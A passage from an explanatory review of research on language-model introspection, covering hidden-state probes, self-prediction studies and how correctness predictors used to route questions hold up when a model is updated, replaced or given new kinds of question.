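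Researchers re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. A classifier given only the words' initial vectors predicted the labels at least as well. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell to nearly that of always guessing the most common label. In another experiment, four open models had to detect when someone had altered their hidden states to push them towards a concept. They often gave the same response when an ordinary prompt had pushed them towards it, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the alteration.

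Other studies find that models have some private access to their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports this for leading models on tests designed to exclude outside inference. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of its answer than from an explanation by a different model family, even a stronger one. Both studies concern what a model will do, not whether its answer will be correct.

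### When the distinction matters

A trigger can be useful even if none of this amounts to self-knowledge. In the looped-model study, a system that answered only the 70% of cases with the highest probe scores was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 88.4% when it ranked them by features such as length and token probability. That probe read most of the written reasoning, which often already stated the conclusion. The paper doesn't claim that the model itself has access to the signal, and an operator doesn't need the model to have that access. If the model and the mix of questions stay the same, the trigger may only need to detect general difficulty.

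The distinction matters once developers update the model. If an update teaches it many facts about films, a text-only predictor trained on the old model's mistakes will keep sending film questions to the search engine. A probe that detects successful recall could adjust without retraining, as KEEN's scores did when Gottesman and Geva taught a model about new subjects. But this isn't guaranteed, since most models in Fu and colleagues' tests became worse at judging whether they could answer.

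Replacing the model raises the same problem. If the old and new models are both right or both wrong on 80% of factual questions, a perfect predictor of the old model's success would be wrong about the new model on the other 20%. An operator would need graded answers from the new model, whether the trigger uses text or hidden states.

Methods can also be tested on new kinds of question. The correctness direction did worse than a text-only baseline on TriviaQA for most models but usually did better on new subjects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* moved probes between three sets of questions and measured how much of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome they kept. Llama 3.2 3B's probes kept 81%. Those for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B did worse on average than always making that guess, although Gemma's had the largest advantage on their original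 questions. A probe that scores well on familiar questions may therefore fail on new ones, even if it reads the model's hidden states.
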